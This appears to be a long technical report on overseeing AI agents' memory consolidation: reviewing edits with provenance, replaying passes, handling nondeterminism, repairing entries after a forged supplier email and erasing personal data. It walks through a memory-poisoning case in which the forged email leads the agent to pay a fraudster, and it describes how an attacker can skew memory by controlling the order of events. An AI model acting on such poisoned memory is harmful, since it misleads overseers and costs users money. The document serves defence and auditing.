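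In the pizza order that went wrong, the agent logged that it had put three items in the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket held only two. A memory reviewer can make the same mistake by reading the pass's summary instead of the store.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they often justified it by saying that the agent's process was reasonable. A provenance display could mislead reviewers in the same way. A diagram in which the pass opens B, opens C and writes E also looks reasonable, but it doesn't show that neither note told the agent to pay.

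In the third study, a new display built on these findings helped participants find errors 0.65 standard deviations faster. Accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful effect. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These figures are rough because the study had only twelve participants, but a display that makes reviewers faster and more confident without making them more accurate could do harm. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

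Other displays have produced better results on a different task. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered 95% of questions about an agent's run correctly with a new visual display, compared with 76% using ordinary logs. In *AgentGUI* (2026), which had eight participants, the figures were 93% and 80%. But participants in these studies had to find a particular piece of information or explain a given problem, while someone reviewing a consolidation pass doesn't know whether there is a problem to find.

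The number of edits people have to review also affects how well they review them. The Singapore Consensus reports that Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability: people get used to confirmation requests and start approving them without looking. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending fewer, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. A reviewer asked to approve all 200 edits one by one might therefore catch fewer bad ones than a reviewer asked to look carefully at 20.

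### The closest trial so far

No published trial seems to have tested whether provenance helps people catch bad memory edits. The closest work, *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), began by interviewing twelve developers who use programming agents. Eleven rarely looked at individual memory entries, and ten usually checked the memory only after something had gone wrong. One opened his agent's memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. All twelve wanted the agent to ask before it wrote to memory.

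The researchers then built a system that does this. Before each task, it proposes new entries and points out stale, duplicate or conflicting ones, and it changes nothing until the developer approves. They compared it with automatic memory and with a shared text file, giving 44 people each version for about two hours of programming. Afterwards, participants rated how closely each stored entry matched what they wanted the agent to remember. The average rating was 88.0% with the review system, 77.6% with automatic memory and 66.2% with the text file. People who reviewed the changes also built better software and didn't report a higher workload.

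The study is good evidence that review is practical and gives people a memory closer to the one they want. It can't show how many bad edits reviewers would catch, because the researchers planted none. The ratings may also overstate the review system's benefit, since people were judging entries they had approved themselves. The versions differed in many ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of showing sources.

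Other work leaves the same gap. *What should AI forget?* (2026) tested controls over an AI's memory but measured usability, mental effort and trust. Wang and colleagues (not the team that re-created the inbox incident) surveyed how researchers record agents' behaviour, and describe tests of source attribution and contamination in memory as underdeveloped. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying on artificial checking tasks or on theory alone. A team that wants to know whether provenance helps its reviewers will therefore have to test this itself.

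### A test with planted edits

The team starts with a copy of a real store and the output of a real pass. Two people who know the work go through the edits and agree on which are sound. They then plant faults of the kinds that rank highest, and give each fault a sound twin that looks much the same. Without the twins, a reviewer could score well by rejecting every rewrite of a rule. Some pairs for the invoice store might be:

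| Old entry | Planted fault | Sound twin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Check with Lee before changing a supplier's address" | "Lee often checks address changes" | "Before changing any supplier's address, check with Lee" |
| "Hold Birch's invoices until 30 June" | Deleted on 20 May | Deleted on 2 July |
| "An email says Cedar now wants payment in 10 days" | "Cedar's payment term is 10 days" | "Cedar wants payment in 10 days, according to an email; unconfirmed" |

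Half the reviewers see the old and new text only. The other half also see each entry's sources, who supplied them, and a link to the original passage. The team assigns people to the two groups at random and doesn't tell them how many faults there are. It then calculates three figures for each group:

catch rate = planted faults rejected or correctly amended ÷ planted faults shown

false-alarm rate = sound edits rejected ÷ sound edits shown

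minutes per edit = total reviewing time ÷ edits reviewed

It should also ask how confident reviewers are in each decision, given how confident Grunde-McLaughlin's participants were in their mistakes.

Suppose one reviewer from each group goes through 200 edits, of which 40 are faults, with these invented results:

| | Text only | Text and provenance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults caught | 24 of 40 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
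| False alarms | 16 of 160 (10%) | 8 of 160 (5%) |
| Minutes per edit | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With provenance records, reviewers would spend 200 more minutes and catch eight more faults, or one for every 25 extra minutes. That would be well worth the time for payment rules, but probably not for notes about invoice layouts. However, a difference of this size could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, the team needs about 80 judgements of planted faults in each group. It also needs several reviewers, or the difference might only reflect one person being more careful than another.

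The catch rate can also be used to correct the sampling arithmetic, which assumed that the reviewer recognises every bad edit. If 5% of the edits are bad, a reviewer who catches 60% of bad edits would still find none in a sample of 59 about 17% of the time, since (1 − 0.05 × 0.6)⁵⁹ ≈ 0.17. To support the same claim, that reviewer would need to check 99 edits and find none bad.

False alarms matter more in daily use than in the test, because real passes should contain fewer faults. If 2% of 1,000 edits are bad, a reviewer with the better results in the table catches 16 of the 20 bad ones and wrongly rejects 49 of the 980 good ones. Three out of four rejections would be mistaken. A mistaken rejection does little harm if it only keeps the old entry, but that entry could contain an outdated bank account or an approver who has left the company.

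Reviewers may also be more alert during a test than during routine work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends mixing known-bad items, or near misses from the past, into normal approvals and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also suggests limiting approvals per hour, and pausing less important agents or adding reviewers when the work exceeds the limit. Past mistakes are especially useful as planted edits because invented ones contain only the faults that somebody thought of. A separate program has to keep the list of planted edits and refuse to attach the memory store to the agent while any of them remain in it. Otherwise, a fault that the reviewer misses becomes part of the agent's memory.

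## Re-running a consolidation pass to test an explanation

A reviewer who restores D may still not know why the pass deleted it. The model gave "stale" as its reason, although D was in force until 1 June, and the finance team's instruction to tidy up old notes may have mattered more. An overseer can test these explanations by replaying the pass, first on the same inputs and then with one input changed. Replays show how often the pass makes an edit and which inputs the edit depends on. The team must have saved the inputs, and the test takes many runs because a language model can write different text from identical inputs.

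### What to save for a replay

Software developers have a strict version of this practice. A build, the step that turns source code into a finished program, is reproducible if anyone with the same code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Two people can then compare hashes of their results, and a mismatch means something differed. Developers first have to remove small sources of variation, such as the time of the build and the order in which a computer lists its files, both of which also matter in a consolidation pass.

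| Item | For the invoice pass | If it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snapshot of the old store | A, B, C and D as they stood when the pass began | Later notes get into the replay |
| Transcripts, and their order | Every session the pass could read, including that of 4 May | Nobody can test whether F came from a transcript |
| Model version | The exact version, or the weights of an open model | The replay may test a different model |
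| Prompts and instructions | The full text, including "tidy up old notes" | Nobody can test whether the instruction caused the deletion |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, length limits, available tools | The replay may be more or less variable than the original |
| Code | The version of the pass software and its libraries | A repaired bug can hide the cause |
| Date and time | 20 May, 02:00 | See below |

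If somebody replays the pass on 10 June and the software uses the real date, D will be out of date and deleting it will be correct. The replay would then make the original deletion look correct too, although it was a mistake. The team should save a hash of each item with the record so that, before a replay, it can check that nobody has swapped in a newer prompt or a later copy of the store.

The team should also save every model reply and tool result so that it can replay the original run by feeding the saved replies through the same code without calling the model. The replay should produce exactly A2, E and F. If F is missing, either the code has changed or something other than the recorded run wrote F.

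Dreams covers part of this list, since its job record identifies the main inputs and Anthropic keeps the transcripts until the developer deletes them. But the documented request has no field for temperature, seed or date, and the input store may have changed since the dream began. Anthropic also owns the pipeline's prompts and code and can change them. Re-running a dream is therefore a less exact test than replaying a pass whose software the team controls.

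### Packaging the record

*Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) describes a format, Workflow Run RO-Crate, that could hold all of this. It was designed for scientific computing, and six workflow systems supported it when the paper was written. A crate is a folder with a metadata file at the top that describes the contents and how they relate. The central entry in that file, called an action, represents the run and links to the software, the inputs, the outputs and the person or organisation responsible. It can also give the start and end times. Inputs that are not files, such as a temperature of 0.7, are recorded as named values. The terms correspond to those of PROV, so a team that already writes PROV records can reuse much of its work.

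The format has three levels of detail. Process Run Crate describes programs that ran without a predefined workflow, which suits a pass where the model decides what to open. Workflow Run Crate adds the planned workflow, and Provenance Run Crate also records each step and its intermediate results. A system like MindMemOS, which checks a group of memories and then writes a plan, could use Provenance Run Crate to record the plan as an intermediate result.

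A companion tool, Runcrate, can re-run a computation from its crate if the workflow is written in a particular standard language. Leo and colleagues used it to repeat an analysis of pathology images. They warn that a full repeat is not always possible, and recommend containers, which package a program with the other software it needs. A container can hold the code of a consolidation pass, but not a model that runs only on its provider's servers.

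### Why temperature zero does not fix the text

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. For token i with score zᵢ and temperature T,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps. At T = 1 the highest-scoring step, looking up the order, has a probability of 64%, and at T = 0.5 it has 87%. The formula doesn't work at zero, so software usually treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time.

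Even a run with random choices can repeat exactly. Hydari and Iqbal show this one token at a time. If two copies of a model have the same weights, input text and stream of random numbers, and their arithmetic gives the same results, they produce the same first token. Their input text for the second token is then the same, so they produce the same second token, and so on to the end.

On most hosted services, the arithmetic varies from run to run. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,230 + 4) + 4 gives 1,230, because rounding removes each 4, while 1,230 + (4 + 4) gives 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order changes. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its additions. Batch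 size depends on how busy the server is, which customers can't see or control. The different rounding slightly shifts the model's scores for possible next tokens, so when two tokens are almost tied, the model can pick a different one.

The lab sent one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 went on to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In a consolidation pass, one changed word can affect everything after it, because the model keeps reading its own text and may open a different note next. *LLM-42* (2026), which presents a system for repeatable output, likewise attributes the problem to small numerical drifts that spread through the model's layers and from one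 token to the next. In November, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) noted that a prompt can still give different text when run alone than when run in a batch.

Teams that run an open model themselves can make its output repeatable. When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the run time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version, which also accepts a seed for each request so that runs above temperature zero are repeatable too.

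Customers of hosted models have to measure the variation instead. *MemCode* (2026), which tests a memory system, ran the same 1,540 questions six times at temperature zero, and the number of correct answers varied by 13. That range is small, but individual answers can change without changing the total. *AgentFairBench* (2026) used a hosted model whose temperature its researchers could not set, and got a different score on about two thirds of repeated identical calls. Dreams doesn't offer a temperature setting either, so its users shouldn't assume that the variation is small.

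### When the provider withdraws the model

Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can re-run the pass as it was. A successor may have a similar name, but if it deletes D in 14 of 20 replays, that is evidence about the successor. Recording the exact model version at least keeps the team from confusing the two. *MEME* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, lists dated versions for several of its models, such as gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14.

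A playback still works after the model is retired because it uses the saved replies. It can confirm how those replies became the new store, but not what the model would have done with C removed. Before the shutdown date, a team could run the tests it expects to need for passes that changed payment rules. It could also run the old and new models side by side to learn how differently they edit. A team that uses an open model can avoid the problem by keeping the weights.

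### Twenty runs of the invoice pass

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, show why it is useful to compare actions rather than scores. They gave simulated clinical tasks to two small open models and ran each task five times with identical inputs. With the larger model at temperature 0.7, the agent placed at least one medical order in 43 of the 50 tasks. The orders differed between runs in all 43, and in 26 the agent placed an order in some runs but not in others. In 22 of the 43, all five runs failed the benchmark, so the scores did not show these differences.

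They also needed a rule for when two orders count as the same. A memory team needs a similar rule because E's wording will vary slightly between replays. The team could count any entry that tells the agent to pay into the new account as E. It could count D as deleted only if no entry says that Lee may approve until 1 June, so moving D's text into another entry would not count as a deletion. The team should set these rules before it looks at the results.

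Suppose the team replays the invoice pass 20 times and the pass deletes D in 14 of them. The observed rate is p = 14/20 = 0.7, but another 20 runs would probably give a different number. Bellibatlu and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which suits small samples. For n runs and 95% confidence, z = 1.96 and the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 14 out of 20 this gives

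(0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or about 48% to 85%.

The deletion was therefore not a rare event, and the team should expect to see it again if the pass is rerun unchanged. But the team can't quite conclude that the pass deletes D more often than not. With 70 deletions in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 78%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Some software, including the test program in *MemForm* (discussed below), saves the model's replies and returns the saved copy when it receives the same input again. With this cache on, 20 replays may be one run copied 20 times. The same is true at temperature zero on a server with fixed arithmetic. There, a single exact repeat is good evidence that the team saved all the inputs that mattered, but measuring a tendency requires varying something, such as the seed.

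### Changing one input at a time

To find out whether E and F depend on C, the team removes C from the old store and runs the pass another 20 times. Removing C alone may change little, because the pass can find the account number again in the transcript of 4 May. The team therefore has to remove the original email from the transcript too. It should replace it with a harmless email from Acme of about the same length, so that the replay differs from the first runs in as few ways as possible.

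Any other note that came from the email also has to be removed. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an agent built new skills from earlier ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing all their descendants recovered more.

These invented results show what such tests might find, with 20 runs in each row:

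| Inputs | D deleted | New account recorded for payment | F added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As on 20 May | 14 | 17 | 8 |
| Without C | 15 | 16 | 7 |
| Without C or the email | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| D's end date moved to 1 September | 13 | 17 | 8 |

The new account depends on the email, since it appeared in 17 runs with the email and in none without it. Note C on its own hardly matters, so deleting it before the next pass would not keep the account out of memory.

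The email's effect on F is less clear. If it had none, a gap at least as large as 8 against 3 would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. IBM's team disregarded small differences between its runs for the same reason. If the true rates are 40% and 15%, about 50 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The last row tests the model's own explanation. If the pass had deleted D because its end date was near, moving that date to September should have saved it in many of the runs. The pass still deleted it in 13, so "stale" explains the pass's behaviour poorly. The instruction to tidy up old notes is the next thing to change. If D usually survives without that instruction, the finance team can fix the problem by rewording the instruction.

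### How the order of the notes changes the result

Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, found that merging the same experiences in a different order can change what an agent does later. Each case had about six records of successful actions, half supporting the right action for the later task and half a rival. A model read the records one at a time and, after each, updated a memory of at most 120 words. The agent then answered a multiple-choice question using only that memory.

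The results cover only questions that the agent got right both without memory and with a memory from an order that ended on the right action. When the order ended on the rival action, the agent switched to the rival in 37.1% of these questions with Claude Sonnet 5 and 95.1% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Four other models fell in between. The temperature was zero throughout.

Pan and colleagues had chosen those orders to mislead. With random orders, Claude kept to the right action 83.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 77.5%, compared with 62.4% and 42.1% with the misleading orders. The last record had the most influence. In a further test, the agent chose the rival 65.8% of the time when the last record supported it and 9.4% when the last record supported the right action. The order of the earlier records also mattered. With a rival record fixed in last place, shuffling the others changed the outcome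 for 55.6% of the questions.

The effect almost disappeared when the model read all the records together. On one set of questions, switches to the rival fell from 53.7% to zero for DeepSeek and from 33.5% to 1.7% for Claude.

The design probably makes order matter more than it would in a typical store. The prompt told the model to keep a single preference, to revise it when a new record conflicted, and not to invent conditions that would let both records be true. A model with more freedom could note that Acme's account is in dispute. Pan and colleagues also say that their rates don't estimate how common the problem is in real systems, but they do show that an attacker could produce a misleading order just by controlling when events reach the agent, as a fraudster can by choosing when to send an email.

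*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* provides related evidence from a test without an attacker. GPT-5.4 started with 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory, and it had the correct solutions while writing its notes. When it consolidated all 19 in one update, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. When it updated its notes after each puzzle, it solved 52.6% by the tenth round. This result reflects repeated rewriting as well as order.

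A faithful replay therefore has to present the notes and transcripts in their original order. Shuffling them afterwards tests whether that order affected the result. If E appears only when the pass reads C after B, the merge depends partly on the order in which the pass happened to read them. With Dreams, the archived transcript shows the original reading order, but the documented request has no way to impose it on a new run.

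### What the pass did on 20 May

A replay shows what the process tends to do, so it can't replace the original record of what happened. Even if D survives all 20 replays, the log still shows that the pass deleted it at 02:34 on 20 May. The deletion may be rare (the Wilson interval for 0 out of 20 extends to 16%), the team may have failed to save an input that mattered, or the provider may have changed something on its servers. If the original log were missing, 20 deletions in 20 replays would make it likely that the pass had deleted D, but an employee could still have done it by hand.

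Source-removal tests have the same limit. Suppose larger samples confirm that the pass adds F in 40% of runs with the email and 15% without it. Then roughly three in eight of the runs that add F would probably have added it anyway, and the counts can't show whether the run of 20 May was one of them. An audit report should therefore state separately that the log shows the pass added F and that replays without the email added F less often.

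## Undoing bad edits and erasing personal data

An audit can show that E came from a forged email, but E is still in the store, and the agent will read it before the next payment. The overseer has to remove E and everything the agent derived from it, and deal with whatever the agent did in the meantime. Few systems help with this. Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works they coded. They found none that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

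### Repairing the store after C proves false

Suppose nobody reviewed the pass of 20 May, and the agent has used the new store ever since. On 27 May, at a user's request, it notes (G) "Birch's invoices need a purchase order number". On 28 May it pays Acme's $8,000 invoice and notes (H) "Acme's new account works; $8,000 paid on 28 May". On 10 June Acme asks where its money is. Dana rings the number on file and learns that Acme never changed banks.

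The repair then goes as follows:

1. Find the bad source. This is the email of 4 May rather than C, because a later pass could take the account number from the transcript again. The overseer revokes both.
2. Follow the lineage graph to everything derived from the email. It leads to C, then E, then H. It leads to F only if the pass recorded the email as F's source. If not, the overseer has to find F among the entries with no source.
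3. Withdraw all of these entries before repairing any of them, so that the agent can't pay another invoice from E in the meantime.
4. Restore or recompute each one. E goes, and B comes back in its original words, since it never depended on the email. F goes too. H contains a real event, so the overseer replaces it with "$8,000 went to a fraudulent account on 28 May; Acme's invoice is still unpaid".
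5. List the actions taken while the entries were in use. The session logs show who read C, E, F or H between 4 May and 10 June. The payment goes to the bank, which may still be able to recall it, and somebody checks whether the agent also confirmed the new account to anyone by email.

The graph does not lead to A or D, because neither edit drew on the email. But the payment went through without approval partly because A was gone, so the overseer also has to review the other edits from the same pass.

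The rollback should restore A but not D, because D ended on 1 June. Restoring D as a current entry on 10 June would give Lee an authority that has lapsed. Ding and colleagues cite research showing that a rollback must meet certain conditions, such as not raising an entry's authority or widening its scope.

### Why a whole snapshot restores too much

It would be quicker to put back the complete copy of the store from the start of the pass. The table shows the result.

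| Entry | Store on 10 June | After restoring the 20 May snapshot | After the selective repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Replaced by A2 | Back | Back |
| B | Merged into E | Back | Back |
| C | Merged into E | Back, with the fraudster's account | Revoked |
| D | Deleted | Back, although out of date | In the history only |
| E and F | Present | Gone | Gone |
| G | Present | Lost | Kept |
| H | Present | Lost, with its note of the payment | Corrected |

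Restoring the snapshot would delete G, a correct instruction from a user, along with three weeks of other good notes. It would also bring back C, which was already in the store when the pass began. A snapshot from before 4 May would leave C out but lose even more. The overseer still needs the later snapshot because it has the exact wording of A and B.

### Withdrawing and rebuilding everything derived from a source

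*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) automates the middle steps of this repair. The software follows the lineage links from the bad source and withdraws every entry it reaches. It then sorts the derived entries into those it can rebuild from what remains and those it can only remove. A rebuilt entry returns to service only if it passes a set of checks and every other affected entry it needs has been rebuilt too.

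Rebuilding costs model calls, so the software chooses which entries are worth it. If entry i has value wᵢ and costs cᵢ to rebuild, it maximises

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ) xᵢ, with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever i needs j,

where xᵢ is 1 if it rebuilds the entry and 0 if not, and λ sets how much cost matters. Take λ = 0.3, and suppose that E is worth 1 and costs 4 to rebuild, while a supplier overview that draws on E is worth 5 and costs 2. On its own, E scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and isn't worth the trouble. The overview scores 5 − 0.6 = 4.4 but can't return without E, so the software rebuilds both for a total of 4.2.

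Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems on records of tool use and long tasks. After a source had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete, the six systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design as long as the lineage is complete. It restored far fewer entries than it withdrew. Of the entries it considered repairable, it restored between 5.1%, after deletions in the long tasks, and 45.1%, after corrections to tool records. Trying to repair everything would have restored only slightly more entries and taken 1.3 to 1.8 times as much work.

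When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in service, and with 5% removed, 61.8% did. Each missing link keeps the search from reaching the entries beyond it. If the pass had failed to record that E came from C, the search would have stopped at C, and E and H would have stayed in service.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the last step, listing what the agent did, in more detail. The system records tool actions in the lineage graph next to the entries that led to them. When somebody retracts an entry, the software revokes the facts derived from it, sets summaries aside for rebuilding, and marks each action as compensated or "leaked", meaning it can't be undone. An exhaustive check of a small version of the protocol, covering 5.5 million states, found no derived record that was missed.

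The log entry "compensated" only records that somebody should reverse the action, though. The software does not reverse it. Li and colleagues also fix in advance whether each tool is reversible, but a bank transfer may be reversible in the morning and final by the evening.

### Recovering from a half-finished update

Restoring the complete earlier state is right in one case. Suppose the pass edits the store in place and crashes at 02:33, after removing B and C but before writing E. No later edits exist yet, so restoring can't discard any good ones.

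*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a different system from MemTX, has a rollback procedure designed for such faults. Before an update, the software saves a list of which version of each entry is current. After the update, it closes and reopens the database and checks whether the records are consistent. If an outside detector reports a failure, the software restores the whole saved list, reopens the database and repeats the check. The faulty versions stay in the history, marked as rolled back.

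They injected four kinds of lasting fault into stores built from 68 conversation histories. In the hardest setting, the fault affected 16 of 64 current entries. MemTxn recovered the complete earlier state in all 272 runs, without being told which records the fault had affected. A simpler method undid only the entry that the update was meant to change, so in the example it would restore B but not C. It failed in all 136 runs with half-finished updates or mismatched event records.

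These are good results for a narrow problem, since Cui and colleagues exclude repeated faults, simultaneous updates and damage to the saved list itself. The real invoice pass would not have triggered a recovery, because every write succeeded.

MemTxn also checks updates before they take effect. Every word of a new value must appear in the cited passage in the same order. In a test, this rule accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 that Cui and colleagues had altered by adding a negation, swapping words or reordering them. It would reject A2, because "usually" is not in A. It would reject nearly every accurate paraphrase too, so it doesn't suit a pass that rewrites prose.

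When two sources conflict, MemTxn shows the agent the later one. This raised scores by 17 to 24 points over plain retrieval in five representative set-ups, on a benchmark that counts the latest statement as correct. In one question, the store first gives the film director Cédric Klapisch's citizenship as French and later as Malaysian, and the benchmark counts Malaysian as correct. Under the same rule, MemTxn would show the agent the fraudster's account instead of the old one.

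### Retiring entries so that they can return

Repair is easier if the pass never destroys anything. The memory system in *MEMOIR* archives the original entries after a merge and marks an entry as retired when a newer fact replaces it. The agent no longer finds a retired entry, but its text and links remain, so restoring D would only require changing its status.

MEMOIR proposes retiring an entry when it is very similar to another and a simple word-based detector finds signs that the two contradict each other. A model then judges the pair under three differently worded prompts, and at least two of the three verdicts must favour replacement. In a preliminary test on ten stores, the system retired 24 entries and prevented 68 of 82 retrievals of outdated information. An independent check found no mistaken retirements, but with only 24 cases the true error rate could be as high as 12%. These figures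 do not cover restoring retired entries.

MEMOIR also tested deleting entries that looked dispensable, and the results are a stronger argument for keeping the originals than those numbers. An independent model judged that 83.9% of the deletions under one rule and 63.6% under another had lost information. Even careful software seems to be bad at predicting which entries will be needed again.

On Anthropic's service, an overseer can restore an entry from the version log, though not with a single command. A developer fetches the old version and writes its text back, which adds a new version to the history. The write request can include the hash of the text the developer last read. If an agent has changed the entry since then, the service rejects the write, so the repair can't accidentally overwrite newer work.

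### Taking text out of the history

Everything so far depends on keeping old text, so an overseer who has followed good auditing practice has more copies to find when someone asks for personal data to be erased. Suppose the user's message that led to D explained that Dana was away for an operation, and the agent's first version of D repeated this. In the autumn, Dana asks the company to erase the reason for her absence. By then it may be in the transcript, the version log, the tombstone for D, two snapshots, an export and the package saved for replays.

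Anthropic's version log has a redaction function for this purpose, which removes the text of a past version but keeps the record of who made the change and when. After redaction, the log would still show that a session wrote a version of D, but not the text about Dana. Developers can't redact the current version of a live memory, so they must first write a new version or delete the memory. Redaction covers one version at a time, and developers have to erase transcripts, exports and cloned stores separately.

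Teams that build their own hash chain also need to prevent people from guessing erased text from its hash. If the text is short and the hash is plain, anyone can hash every likely candidate and compare the results. A five-digit code, for example, has only 100,000 possibilities. The team can prevent this by mixing a long random value into each hash and destroying that value when it erases the text. The chain stays valid after the value is destroyed.

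Most memory software falls well short of this. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something. Each system had to remove the right information, keep the rest, still learn similar facts later, and resist attempts to extract what it had removed. No system did all four for more than 1.5% of the requests, and most never did.

Copies outside the memory store add to the problem. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) lists three places from which an agent can recover erased information: its memory, its model's weights, and the tools it can use to look the information up again. The agent could find Dana's operation again in the company's mailbox, for example. The list of revoked entries that stops a pass from adding them again doesn't help here, since it would have to contain the text Dana wants erased, so the company has to delete the information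 from the source.

### Erasing a whole lineage by destroying a key

Encryption lets a company erase copies of a text without finding them. If the company encrypts the text and later destroys the key, every copy becomes unreadable, including those in old backups. In agent memory, however, the model writes new texts from old ones, and the new texts have their own keys, so destroying the original key does not erase them.

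*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, November 2026) presents LinEra, a solution for deleted data that survives in other memory entries. In the paper's example, a user called Alice gives her assistant a new door code, 74200. That evening, the assistant includes the code in a summary of the day and also saves it in a separate note. A week later, it uses the summary to write a profile entry. Deleting Alice's message leaves the code in the summary, the note and the profile entry.

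LinEra computes the key of each derived text from the keys of its sources:

k(message) = F(S, m)

k(summary) = H(k(message) ‖ keys of the day's other messages ‖ F(S, s))

k(profile) = H(k(summary) ‖ F(S, p))

S is the store's secret, and m, s and p are random labels for the three texts. F and H are functions whose output nobody can predict without the input. To forget the message, the software replaces S with a version that gives the same result for every label except m. Nobody can then compute the message's key, which is needed to compute the summary's key, which is needed to compute the profile's. The note of the code becomes unreadable in the same way.

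Ameur and colleagues prove that somebody who later steals everything ever written to storage, together with the current secret, learns nothing about the content of the forgotten message or of anything derived from it. The proof doesn't cover copies that left the system before the request, the model's weights, or a second message in which Alice repeats the code. The lineage graph stays readable, including the size and time of each entry. This leaks a little private information, but it lets an auditor still see that an entry existed and what came from it.

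The guarantee also requires the software to count everything in the model's context as a source, as MemLineage does in its Coarse setting. To test this, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations. After a request to forget them, an attacker with every file and the current keys recovered 70 secrets when the software had used ordinary deletion, 67 when each text had an independent key, and none with LinEra. When the software counted only the three most similar texts as sources, the topics of 13 secrets leaked.

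Such broad lineage means that forgetting one message destroys many entries that merely shared a context with it. If a model wrote an entry from f messages and users ask the system to forget a random share p of all messages, the entry survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f.

With p = 1%, 96% of entries survive when f = 4, but only 16% survive when f = 180. The measured losses followed the same pattern but were somewhat smaller for the long contexts, because f varies from entry to entry.

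| How the model wrote its memories | Derived memories lost when 1% of messages are forgotten | Answer score before | After forgetting | After rebuilding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From whole sessions and earlier summaries | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| From four messages at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, and covers only questions whose evidence had not been forgotten. Rebuilding the lost entries took 19 minutes in the first case. The encryption itself is fast. In a store of a million items, writing one took 0.28 milliseconds and forgetting one took 9 milliseconds. When memories were built on earlier ones, forgetting took 60 milliseconds in a store of 100,000, because a typical message had about 13,000 descendants.

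A consolidation pass is close to the worst case for erasure. If the invoice pass had read all four notes in one context, erasing the message behind D would also make A2, E and F unreadable. In a trial with the memory product mem0, erasing a few messages left only 3 of 130 entries intact. Giving the model notes in small groups limits how many entries are lost.

A tamper-evident log stays valid after the keys are destroyed, as long as it contains hashes of the encrypted texts. But once D's source is gone, nobody can replay the 20 May pass on its original inputs.

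### What European law asks for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased, which can conflict with the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk AI systems keep logs.

| Rule | Who it binds | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 17 | Organisations that control personal data | Erase it on a valid request, "without undue delay" |
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems, by design | Be able to record events automatically over the system's lifetime |
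| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of such systems | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use them | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

Ameur and colleagues argue that when Article 17 is applied to agent memory, what the system inferred from a message is harder to erase than the message itself. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company needs for legal claims or must keep by law. The company could therefore probably refuse to erase the forged email while it pursues the fraudster.

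The laws conflict less than they seem to. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the six-month minimum unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". Keeping the time, the actor and the operation in the log but removing the text about Dana seems a reasonable way to satisfy both laws. If the service deletes the log after 30 days, the company would have to export it to keep it for six months.

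The logging duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duty to record events now starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that pays supplier invoices is probably not high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants and keeps notes on them normally would be.

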